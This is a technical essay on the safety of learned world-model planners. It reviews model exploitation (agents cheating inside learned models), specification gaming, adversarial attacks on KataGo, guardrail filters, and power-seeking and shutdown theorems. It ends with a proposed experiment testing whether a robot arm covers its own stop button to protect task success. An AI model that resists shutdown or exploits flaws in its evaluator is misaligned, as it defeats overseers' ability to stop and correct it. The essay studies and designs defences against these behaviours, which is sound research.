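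Comparing the model's predictions with images detects some errors that other warning signs miss. In one simulation, a car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. Disagreement within an ensemble of predictors stayed low until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter responded to the mismatch between predictions and images and steered the car away. In tests on a real robot arm with delayed camera images, the filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any of the three filters they compared it with.

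The formal guarantee is much weaker than the one in *JEPA-Shield*. It limits the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius to

$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

with a chosen probability, where *T* is the number of steps and α_traj an allowance from an earlier calibration. With the settings from their simulated arm, an episode of 100 steps gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47. The theorem would thus permit errors outside the radius on almost half the steps, including the one on which the gripper reaches the plate. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and say that it offers no formal safety guarantee. Exchangeability can also fail here, because the filter's own interventions lead to movements that the calibration data may lack.

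The method should work best against errors that persist, such as those from a slippery floor or a slow camera, because the first few mistakes warn of later ones. An error that a planner finds by searching may give no such warning. The predictions could be accurate across the counter and wrong only about the last move over the plate, so the radius would stay small until then. The filter also can't react to a hazard that the encoder leaves out, since it compares only embeddings. Altered camera input can also make these planners fail, as Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues found with DINO-WM and LeWM in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), although more robust encoders reduce the problem.

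For some hazards, engineers can avoid relying on the learned model. Zhong, Liu and Wang use a JEPA to predict what will happen but leave the final check to a separate shield based on a conventional model of the robot. They write that "the JEPA world model does not provide a safety guarantee". In the kitchen, the arm's joint sensors give the gripper's position, so if someone has measured where the hot plate is, a simple calculation can show whether the next move would bring the gripper within 2 centimetres of it. A longer search can't exploit errors in the embedding to get past that check. But the check covers only what engineers can measure and write down, and it wouldn't stop the arm from tipping the mug and pouring coffee over someone's hand.

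## What Dreamer and MuZero agents have shown

Few researchers have tested guardrails on JEPA planners, but two older families of agents, Dreamer and MuZero, also use a learned world model to choose actions. Their failures and successes are evidence about JEPA planners too, except for those that depend on a part JEPA planners lack.

### How Dreamer and MuZero work

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), learns its behaviour from imagined experience. Its world model turns each observation into a latent state and learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and the observation itself. A policy network then trains inside the model. Starting from a situation the agent has actually met, the policy picks an action and the model predicts the result, typically for about 15 steps. A critic network estimates the reward that would come later. Training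 adjusts the policy to raise the imagined return, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

$$V_t^{\lambda}=\hat r_t+\gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1})+\lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big)$$

Here *r̂* is the predicted reward, *V* is the critic's estimate and γ is a discount on later rewards. The setting λ, often 0.95, controls how much the return relies on further imagined steps rather than on the critic. When Dreamer acts, the policy network picks the action without search. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this approach background planning and lists four versions of Dreamer that use it.

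MuZero, from DeepMind, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its model predicts the reward for each action, the value of the resulting state (the total reward expected from then on) and a policy prior, which gives each possible next action a probability. It doesn't learn to predict the next image or board. Before each move, MuZero uses this model to build a tree of possible action sequences, extending the promising branches and estimating the value at the end of each. It then favours the action the search tried most often. Training then updates the network using the real rewards and the search results.

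| | Dreamer | MuZero | JEPA planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What trains the model | Predicting observations, rewards and latent states from the agent's own experience | Predicting rewards, values and the search's choices from the agent's own games | Predicting embeddings from recordings of people steering a robot |
| Where the objective comes from | Learned estimates of reward and value | Learned estimates of reward and value | A fixed distance to the goal embedding, plus any guardrail |
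| What the agent optimises when acting | Nothing, because training has already optimised the policy | The choice of action, by tree search | A sequence of actions, by CEM |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a wrong prediction during planning affects the immediate action, while one during imagined learning also spreads into the policy and value networks. A JEPA planner starts a fresh search at every step instead of training one policy against the model, so it has less opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

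### Cheating inside a dream

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two networks on them. One compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and the other predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model. Their search method, CMA-ES, resembles CEM, but each candidate was a set of controller parameters instead of a plan.

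In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they began to form. These movements don't have those effects in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber made it harder for controllers to exploit the world model's errors by adding randomness to its predictions. The model gives probabilities for what happens next, and a temperature setting controls how widely its samples vary. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. Random play averaged 210.

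| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost every imagined game but did no better than random play in the real one. At 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the imagined one, because tricks that depended on one exact response from the model no longer worked reliably. Higher temperatures added so much randomness that the imagined game became too hard to learn from.

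The first row overstates how much the controller exploited the model's flaws. At a temperature of 0.10, the model kept to its most likely predictions, which contained no fireballs, so the monsters never fired whatever the controller did. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation because they disappeared only when the controller moved in particular ways.

This case is relevant to JEPA planners because it shows that training a model without rewards and giving the agent a fixed objective doesn't prevent exploitation. The Doom model learned without rewards, although it did learn to predict death, and the objective was the number of time steps survived. However, the controller had an advantage over CEM because it could read the model's internal memory and learn to manipulate it.

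The remedy carries over less well to V-JEPA 2-AC, whose predictor gives a single embedding instead of a set of probabilities and so has no temperature to raise. Ha and Schmidhuber considered such models easy to exploit. Engineers could add noise to the predicted embeddings, but if the model wrongly predicts that a mug won't slip, small random changes may never produce a prediction in which it does.

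### Model exploitation and specification gaming

The Doom agent's objective was sound, although people often describe the agent as gaming it. An agent that really survived for 2,100 steps would have done what its designers wanted. The fault was in the model, which wrongly predicted that the agent would survive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

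Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. A tester can tell it apart from exploiting errors in the world model by carrying out the plan and scoring the real outcome with the same objective.

| | Predicted score | Real score on the same objective | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model exploitation | Good | Bad | Not achieved |
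| Specification gaming | Good | Good | Not achieved |

In the kitchen, suppose the planner predicts that the gripper will stay 3 centimetres from the hot plate, but the gripper touches it. That is model exploitation if the search chose the plan because of the prediction error. If the gripper does stay 3 centimetres away but pushes a towel onto the plate, the planner has met its objective, but the designers left something out of that objective. A more accurate model would prevent the first accident but not the second.

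If the guardrail is a learned probe that overestimates clearance, the probe could give the real outcome a good score too, and the failure would look like specification gaming. The tester should therefore score the real outcome using the true clearance from the simulator.

### Policies that learn from imagined experience

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained policies for a team battle game with five heroes on each side. The world model tracks the positions, health and abilities of 206 units directly, so it isn't a Dreamer model, but the policies learned only from imagined games, as Dreamer's do. Each imagined episode lasted 1,400 steps. Kieto then tested the policies in the real game against its built-in opponent.

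The policies at first improved to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six training updates. During one collapse, no measure taken inside the model correlated with real wins more strongly than 0.37 in either direction, while the numbers of kills and deaths in real games had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. Kills and deaths fell together because the policy was learning to avoid fights.

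Model error and a poor choice of objective both contributed to the collapse. The model predicted too much reward for gaining experience safely, and the objective included a penalty for dying, so avoiding fights looked attractive. Removing the penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. Adding an anchor, a term that penalises the policy for moving away from an earlier version, prevented it.

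The model had also become inaccurate for the games this policy played. It predicted the right number of tower falls on its training games but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's games. Retraining the model on the policy's latest real games brought the prediction within 16% of the real number and raised the win rate by 9.2 percentage points, with the same method of policy training. With retraining, an anchor and no death penalty, the policy won 70.2% of 600 games from one side of the map, up from 33.7% for the policy Kieto started from. It won none from the other side, where the supplied opponent also won none when it played against itself.

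JEPA planners can also fail without warning. Tian and colleagues found that predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from working ones. A planner that starts a new search at each step does not collapse in the same way, because it has no policy to degrade. Retraining could help both kinds of system, but it requires carrying out the agent's own choices and recording the real outcomes, which is risky around a hot plate.

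Dreamer limits these errors by imagining only short sequences that start from real situations and by collecting new experience throughout training. A short horizon may help planners too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans by gradient descent in a latent model and replans at every step. On Acrobot Swingup, a two-jointed pendulum task, its predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and replanning, but the model may have been unusually accurate on this task.

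Dreamer's models can still make confident predictions about things they haven't learned. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, observed that a model may have been trained on a state and on an action, but never on the two together. It may then predict the result as sharply as if it had been. In their test, a warning based on the entropy of the predictions missed all 20 falls an agent had in its environment.

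They changed the way the model represents uncertainty. DreamerV3 predicts probabilities for categories that describe the next state, and mixes in a fixed 1% of uniform uncertainty. The new version, LucidWM, replaces this with a learned doubt,

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

where *S* is the evidence for a particular transition and *W* is set to 2. With evidence of 198, doubt is 2/200, or 1%. With evidence of 2, it is 50%. Training lowers the evidence wherever experience doesn't support it. Doubt also builds up over an imagined sequence, so 10% at each of 15 steps leaves the end of the sequence with only about 24% of the trust of a fully supported one. LucidWM gave a warning before each of the 20 falls, and using trust to choose actions cut the steps needed in a navigation task from 362 to 190.

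This is closer to the reliability estimates LeCun wants than a novelty score is, because it considers the state and the action together. However, the published method needs categories, and V-JEPA 2-AC predicts continuous numbers. The method might also miss errors like those in the Wall data, where the model had plenty of evidence for a wrong answer. The falls did not come from a search for plans the model would misjudge, so the perfect record may not hold under such a search.

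### How MuZero's model judges unfamiliar plans

MuZero needs its model to predict rewards and values correctly, but the model's latent states don't have to resemble the real world. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a smoothness assumption, that lowering a version of MuZero's training loss also lowers the model's error in estimating the value of the policy that collected the data. The proof doesn't cover other policies, which a planner must also evaluate to find a better one.

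He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this on 30 trained agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that an action sequence really earned over *h* steps with the rewards the model predicted:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

Predictions for an agent's own behaviour were almost exact over short horizons, but the error grew as the horizon approached 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout. The tests also covered every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the less accurately the model evaluated it. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

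He and colleagues then had MuZero search without its policy prior, giving every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network with random continuations inside the model, so that the results depended on the model itself. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but much worse than the same search with the exact rules.

With the prior restored, searching the learned model improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, although the exact model allowed much larger gains. In Breakout, search never beat the policy network. The prior helps because at each branch MuZero tries the action with the highest value of

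$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

where *Q* is the action's estimated value, π its prior probability, *N* the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* about 1.25. After 100 tries at a branch, an untried action gets a bonus of about 6.3 if its prior is 50%, but only 0.13 if its prior is 1%. The search therefore spends most of its time on actions the agent often takes, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that sequences found with the prior had smaller prediction errors than those found without it.

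V-JEPA 2-AC has no such prior, since CEM starts with random movements. The MuZero result therefore suggests that a JEPA planner needs something like the proposal network in CriticJEPA, which keeps the search near recorded movements. But a prior learned from people carrying mugs would only partly protect against this, because people may also reach across the plate when it's cold.

The size of MuZero's errors probably doesn't carry over to JEPAs. Training a model only on rewards does little to make it represent anything else, and *Towards Safe World Models* warns that such models may omit facts that matter for safety. A JEPA learns from the whole scene, though its embedding limits what it retains. He et al. suggest, but didn't test, that models trained to reconstruct observations or keep their latent states consistent might generalise better when data is scarce, which favours LeCun's position.

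Planning can also tolerate some model error. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) studied two board games and three Atari games and found that MuZero's latent states became less accurate as it looked further ahead, but it still played well because planning corrected for the errors. Guardrails leave less room for error, since a single wrong move can violate one.

### SafeDreamer's record

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for LeCun's side. It cites his 2022 architecture and adds a predicted safety cost to DreamerV3. One version plans with constrained CEM, using 500 random samples in each of 6 rounds and a horizon of 15 steps. If too few plans meet the cost limit, it ranks all of them by predicted cost, lowest first. Another version trains a policy on imagined rollouts and doesn't search when it acts.

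The version with a trained policy uses a penalty whose weight changes during learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J^R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J^C(\pi)-b\big)$$

*J^R* is the expected reward of policy π, *J^C* is its expected safety cost and *b* is the limit on that cost. If the cost exceeds the limit, the weight λ rises until the penalty outweighs the reward gained by breaking the rule. This avoids guessing the weight in advance, which was the difficulty with the hot-plate penalty, but the adjustment depends on costs measured during training. A fixed guardrail on V-JEPA 2-AC does not get this feedback.

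Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety Gymnasium tasks using camera images, with five training runs per task. After two million training steps, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent based on Dreamer, with 94.3% less safety cost. Its final cost was close to zero. It also did well in two racing simulations, Car-Racing and FormulaOne. The costs below count the time steps on which the car skidded in Car-Racing or broke a safety rule in FormulaOne.

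| Task | Agent | Average reward | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

In Car-Racing, SafeDreamer removed almost all the skidding and lost less than 2% of the reward compared with DreamerV3. In FormulaOne, it lost about a fifth of the reward. DreamerV3 was not instructed to avoid unsafe driving, so the comparison shows that an agent can learn to follow a safety objective. It does not show that SafeDreamer's world model had no exploitable errors.

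SafeDreamer also had to learn what was unsafe. Huang and colleagues report that it behaved cautiously from the start of training but needed about 1.5 million steps to bring its cost close to zero in FormulaOne. In a driving simulation, it reached the destination in all 10 tests after four million steps, but still had an average cost of 2.2 per episode from collisions or leaving the road.

Other constrained agents levelled off at higher costs. Huang and colleagues attribute the plateau in Safe SLAC, which also uses a learned latent model, to inaccuracies in that model. They also tested a constrained CEM planner that searched with the simulator itself. It still struggled to avoid moving obstacles, which they attribute to its short horizon and the lack of any estimate of later costs. It used only 150 samples per round, so too little search may also have contributed. A planner with a perfect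 predictor can therefore still be unsafe if its horizon is too short or its search fails to find a safe route.

For its image-based tasks, SafeDreamer set the cost limit at 2.0 per episode instead of zero. The learned cost was slightly positive even in safe states, so every plan might have exceeded a limit of zero. A hard constraint on a JEPA planner would have the same problem if the planner's probe gave false alarms.

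SafeDreamer shows that a world model and a guardrail can work together when the environment supplies a safety cost and the agent can learn from its mistakes. That part of LeCun's case also applies to JEPA planners, but SafeDreamer's low violation rate does not, because V-JEPA 2-AC was never trained on safety labels or the results of its own plans. SafeDreamer also used a fixed search budget, so its results don't show what a longer search would do.

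### When the model is exact but the evaluation is wrong

A Go program doesn't have to learn what happens when a player places a stone, because the rules determine the next position. Errors can still come from the network that estimates who is winning. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines such a network with tree search and plays far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

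More search made KataGo lose less often but didn't fix the weakness. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, 82% of 50 games at one million positions, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Because KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, a deeper search can reach the capture and correct the network's mistaken estimate. A JEPA planner doesn't have this advantage, because its deeper predictions come from a learned model and may repeat or add to the error.

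KataGo's faulty evaluation is the part of this example that applies to guardrail probes. Its value network and a guardrail probe are both learned, and either can give a wrong output with high confidence in an unusual state, however accurate the model is. A guardrail that engineers calculate directly from known positions avoids this problem.

Engineers have also tried to repair such faults in KataGo. Its developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original opponent's win rate then fell steadily, and it won none of its 50 games against one later version. But after the opponent was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against that version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes more repairs and another successful attack, which won 56% of games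 when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. This looks more like Byrnes's prediction than LeCun's, since each repair left related errors that the next attack could exploit. But the repairs made the attack require more computation, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make it impractical.

The win rates are weak evidence of how often a guardrail would fail in an ordinary kitchen, where nobody arranges the objects to fool the robot. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before they trained a program to look for it. A guardrail could likewise pass thousands of tests in randomly arranged kitchens and still have a serious weakness. To find it, a tester can run a second search over the positions of the mug, the plate and nearby objects, looking for arrangements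 in which the planner predicts a safe path but the gripper touches the plate.

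## Checking for instrumental subgoals over long horizons

An instrumental subgoal is a state the planner seeks only because it helps reach the goal. For example, a robot might slide a tall pan in front of the wall switch so that nobody can stop the robot. A planner can pursue such subgoals even when the world model and the guardrail make no errors, so testers have to look for them separately.

### What the theorems prove

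Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves among a finite set of states, each with its own reward, and always acts optimally. Suppose a robot can switch itself off or stay on, and staying on lets it leave the mug on the table, on the shelf or in the sink. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. In 18 of them, the best outcome requires the robot to stay on.

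The general theorem applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of all those available after another. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging them favour the first action as favour the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal agents to many decision procedures that can be redirected to other outcomes by changing their settings. A planner that takes a picture of its goal probably qualifies, as long as its search works.

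Philosophers have since questioned how much this predicts about real agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Arguments about catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power even if that meant disempowering humanity.

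Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that they will, but proves that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a kitchen robot doesn't have.

The result closest to the wall switch is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent someone from pressing it, or press it. If the agent prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, it will reliably prevent the press. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about how it treated the button. Thorstad replies that an agent can prefer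 to carry on and still stop when asked, just as his dog drops things on request.

V-JEPA 2-AC is a simpler case than the agents in this debate. It plans only to match a goal picture, so it has none of the competing values in Thorstad's bank example, and it nearly meets Thornley's assumption about the button. Adding a guardrail on the button would make it meet that assumption fully. Since the tester knows the robot's goal, they can calculate whether blocking the switch would help the robot reach it, without asking what most goals would favour.

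### When blocking the switch pays

Suppose there is a 2% chance at every step that someone presses the switch and stops the robot for good. The robot then completes a 50-step task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If it spends the first ten steps covering the switch, someone may still press it during those steps but not afterwards, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, however long the task is.

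| Steps in the task | Success on the direct route | Success after covering the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 25 | 60% | 82% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

For tasks under ten steps, the robot could finish before it covered the switch, so the detour lowers its chance of success. The break-even point stays at ten steps whatever the chance of interruption, because the robot faces the same risk per step on either route. This is a small instance of Tarsney's point, since covering the switch takes ten steps and whether that is worthwhile depends on the goal.

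The planner also has to look far enough ahead. Covering the switch and then finishing the task takes 60 steps, but a planner that scores the distance to the goal gives credit for partial progress, so it may choose the detour with a shorter horizon. If the goal is at least *H* steps away and the planner looks *H* steps ahead, the average progress on the two routes, measured in steps, is

$$\text{direct: }\sum_{k=1}^{H}0.98^k=49\,(1-0.98^H)\qquad\qquad \text{detour: }0.98^{10}\,(H-10)$$

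At a horizon of 25 steps, the direct route averages 19 steps of progress and the detour 12. At 50 steps the averages are 31 and 33, and the detour first averages more progress than the direct route at 47. A tester who raises the horizon from 25 steps to 75 should therefore see the robot start taking detours at around 47, although the point depends on how well embedding distance tracks real progress.

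### Why the predictor may leave out the risk

This comparison requires a predictor that represents the chance of interruption. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts only one outcome for each action, and its L1 loss favours the median one. If the robot keeps moving in 98% of cases, the median outcome is that it keeps moving. Over 50 predicted steps, the arm therefore always reaches the goal, and covering the switch only adds ten useless steps.

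LeWM's squared-error loss instead pushes its predictions toward the average outcome, which at each step is about 98% of an uninterrupted movement. Chaining 50 such predictions gives 49 steps of progress, while the true average is 31. The prediction is too high because a stopped robot stays stopped, but each new prediction starts from an arm that is still moving. A network could in principle carry a "possibly stopped" signal from one prediction to the next, but one-step training on real frames gives it no examples of such in-between states.

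A predictor that jumps many steps at once avoids part of this problem. Over 50 steps, an interruption is more likely than not, and the median run stops after 34. An L1-trained predictor that jumped all 50 steps at once should therefore show the arm stopping short of the goal, unless something covers the switch. In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that takes a variable-length sequence of actions and predicts the result directly. They report a 13% average improvement over LeWM. Their loss is a squared error, so for 50 steps it would favour an embedding nearer the true average.

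A more dependable solution is to train a predictor that outputs several possible futures with their probabilities, and to average the cost over them. With any design, before planning begins, the tester should check that the model predicts interruptions at about the real rate when the switch is uncovered, and none when something covers it.

### Building the test

The simulation can use an arm that moves a cube, with a large button on the table that stops the arm for the rest of the episode. At each step, a simulated hand has a 2% chance of pressing the button. The arm can slide a cover over the button in about ten steps, so that the hand can't press it. The training recordings need many interruptions and enough scenes with the cover in place for the predictor to learn what the cover does. No term in the cost refers to the button or the cover.

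One of the AI Safety Gridworlds puzzles already has this structure. The agent may be stopped in a corridor on its way to the goal, but it can first step on a button that disables the interruption.

The cover's position in the goal picture can spoil the experiment. If the picture shows the cover beside the button, a plan that moves the cover ends further from the picture, so the detour raises the task cost. If it shows the cover on the button, the planner may put it there just to match the picture. A task cost that depends only on the cube's position avoids both problems.

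The tester counts runs in which the arm covers the button before it has finished moving the cube, even though the cover wasn't in its way. Some of these will be accidents, since the arm might knock the cover over the button or the search might favour that corner of the table. To measure how often such accidents happen, the tester uses a blue button that stops the arm in half the scenes and a green button that does nothing in the other half. The hand presses both equally often. To rule out an effect of colour, the tester also runs the test on a second model trained with the colours swapped.

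Another control is a model trained on recordings without interruptions. If *D* is the share of runs with a detour, the effect of the interruptions is

$$(D_{\text{live}}-D_{\text{inert}})_{\text{with interruptions}}-(D_{\text{live}}-D_{\text{inert}})_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose the arm covers the live button in 30% of runs and the inert one in 8%, but covers them in 9% and 8% when it plans with the model trained without interruptions. The effect is (30 − 8) − (9 − 8) = 21 percentage points. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used a similar control on language models, comparing a permitted shortcut that helped with the task to a permitted one that didn't.

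For each starting state, the tester should also write two plans by hand, one that goes straight to the cube and one that covers the button first, and have the model score both. This takes far less computation than a full search, and it lets the tester check the claims in the old argument between Russell and Zador separately. If the plan that covers the button scores better, the objective favours it, as Russell expects. If the search still never finds that plan, Zador was right that a real planner is unlikely to settle on it.

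### How far ahead current planners can plan

Singh (2026) independently reproduced LeWM in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*. The reproduced model reached 94% of TwoRoom goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. With the weights its developers released, LeWM reached 84% and 14%, respectively.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced planning failures over long horizons to the planner's cost function rather than to worsening predictions. After 75 steps, the error in the predicted state was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The cost function used embedding distance, which stops rising at about 80 units from the goal and starts to fall beyond 120, so a planner can lower its cost by moving away. Singh replaced this cost function with a network that estimates how many steps separate two images. Success at 100 steps rose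 from 26% to 98%, with the same predictor and a planner that still looked only 25 steps ahead. On the released weights, a network of this kind reached only 34%, while a cost function based on decoded positions reached 70%. You et al. had also traced failures on this task to the cost function.

A better cost can thus help a planner reach distant goals without a longer horizon. That alone wouldn't produce the protective detour, since at 25 steps the direct route still makes more progress. But the critic in LeCun's design could make the cost reflect long-run risk as well. If the critic learned that an open switch often leads to failure, even a planner with a short horizon might cover the switch. The released planners lack a critic, so a null result from them would not rule out this behavior in the full architecture.

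The range is shorter on robot-arm tasks. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, trained predictors on top of five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2's, and had each model compare an expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The models ranked the expert's actions reliably only when the target was at most five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger did no better. They also tested the released V-JEPA 2-AC on recordings of an unfamiliar robot, where it favoured the recorded actions one step ahead but was close to chance at ten.

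They then replaced the predictor with the simulator itself and scored plans by true distances. With five-step plans, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away. When a target lies beyond the end of the plan, good and bad plans can end about equally far from it. A good plan may even end further away, because the gripper sometimes has to move into position before it can grasp. Covering a switch is the same kind of detour, so a planner that fails at useful detours will also fail to cover the switch.

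With the learned model and replanning, 30-step plans reached 47% of goals, compared with 30% for five-step plans using the same amount of computation. The five-step planner reached 76% when it received subgoals from an expert's run, each five steps ahead.

### Hierarchical planners

A hierarchical planner generates such subgoals itself. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a method called HWM, which uses one predictor for single actions and another for macro-actions. Each macro-action is a list of four numbers that represents a longer stretch of movement. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The first state it predicts along the way becomes the subgoal for the lower planner, which searches for single actions to reach it. Both levels replan after each move.

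H-JEPA, the planner used in CriticJEPA's maze experiment, gives each level its own embedding instead of a shared one. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tested it on several simulated tasks. The table compares both methods with single-level planners.

| Base model | Task | One level | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Real arm, pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Real arm, pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
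| V-JEPA 2-AC | Real arm, open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| DINO-WM | PushT, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| DINO-WM | PushT, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| PLDM | Longest routes in unfamiliar mazes | 44% | 83% |
| LeWM | Four-legged robot in a maze | 18% | 73% (three levels) |

The first two rows matter most for this test. The robot received only a picture of the finished task. To pick up an object, it had to make movements that temporarily took it further from that picture. The single-level planner failed in all 50 trials with each object, but the hierarchical planner usually succeeded. A planner that can make this kind of detour has one of the abilities it would need to cover a switch.

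The improvement may not transfer easily. *vjepa2-hwm*, a model card for an independent reimplementation on V-JEPA 2-AC, reports no successes in 20 attempts at a simulated reaching task, with or without the hierarchy. The upper level's subgoals worked as well as true ones in an offline test, but the lower planner barely moved the arm at the start of an episode.

Newer hierarchies can in principle plan far enough ahead. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a four-level H-JEPA in which each top-level prediction spans 40 steps. The top levels it describes plan 2 to 12 macro-actions, and two top-level predictions would span 80 steps, more than the 60 needed to cover the switch and finish the task. A two-level design in *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) reached about 92% of TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, compared with 48% for HWM.

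But a higher level may drop information about the interruptions. In one of Zhang and Terver's simulations, a second dot moved smoothly and occasionally jumped to a random place. Probes read its position less accurately at higher levels, while the position of the dot that the planner controlled stayed readable. Each level tends to drop what it can't predict over its own timescale, much as single-level JEPA encoders do. A hand that presses a button at random moments is also unpredictable, so the upper levels may drop it. They are more likely to keep the cover, because it stays where the arm leaves it and affects whether the arm keeps moving. The tester should probe every level for both the button presses and the cover. The simulations that involved handling objects showed little of this loss, so the arm and cube may be less affected than the maze.

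### Reading a null result

If a planner never covers the button, the likeliest explanation at present is that it can't, because its horizon is too short or its predictor leaves out the risk. Such a result says little about what a more capable planner would do. It becomes informative only if the planner passes several checks:

- Probes show that the embedding records the button and the cover.
- The model predicts interruptions at roughly the right rate.
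- The same planner completes an equally long detour for an ordinary reason, such as opening a gate in front of the cube.
- When the simulator replaces the predictor and supplies random interruptions, the same search does cover the button.

A planner that passed all four and still went straight for the cube would be good evidence for LeCun's side.

Testers can also use a shorter problem that today's planners can handle. Suppose the simulated hand appears three steps before it presses the stop button, and the arm can block it in two. Over a horizon of ten steps, the direct plan makes three steps of progress before the arm stops, while the plan that blocks the hand first makes eight. Ten steps is well within LeWM's horizon, and because the press is certain once the hand is in view, even a predictor that predicts only one outcome can represent it. This version tests only whether a planner reacts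 to an interruption that is about to happen, not whether it prepares for one that might.

If detours appear, the tester should leave the robot running after it has placed the cube. LeCun holds that a lasting drive to survive has to come from a designer, so he expects any self-protection to end with the task. An arm that covers the button only while it still has work to do would fit both his account and Russell's.

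### Adding a guardrail against it

Once a planner reliably covers the button, the tester can check whether a guardrail stops it. In the worked example, covering the switch raises the chance of success by 46 percentage points for a 50-step task, and by less than 82 points however long the task is. If success is worth *R*, a penalty of 0.82*R* for covering the switch therefore outweighs the benefit for tasks of any length. This supports LeCun's claim that one simple term can be enough, at least for a planner that scores plans by their probability of success. Embedding distance has no fixed scale, so the tester should also try a hard constraint that rejects any plan in which the cover ends up on the button.

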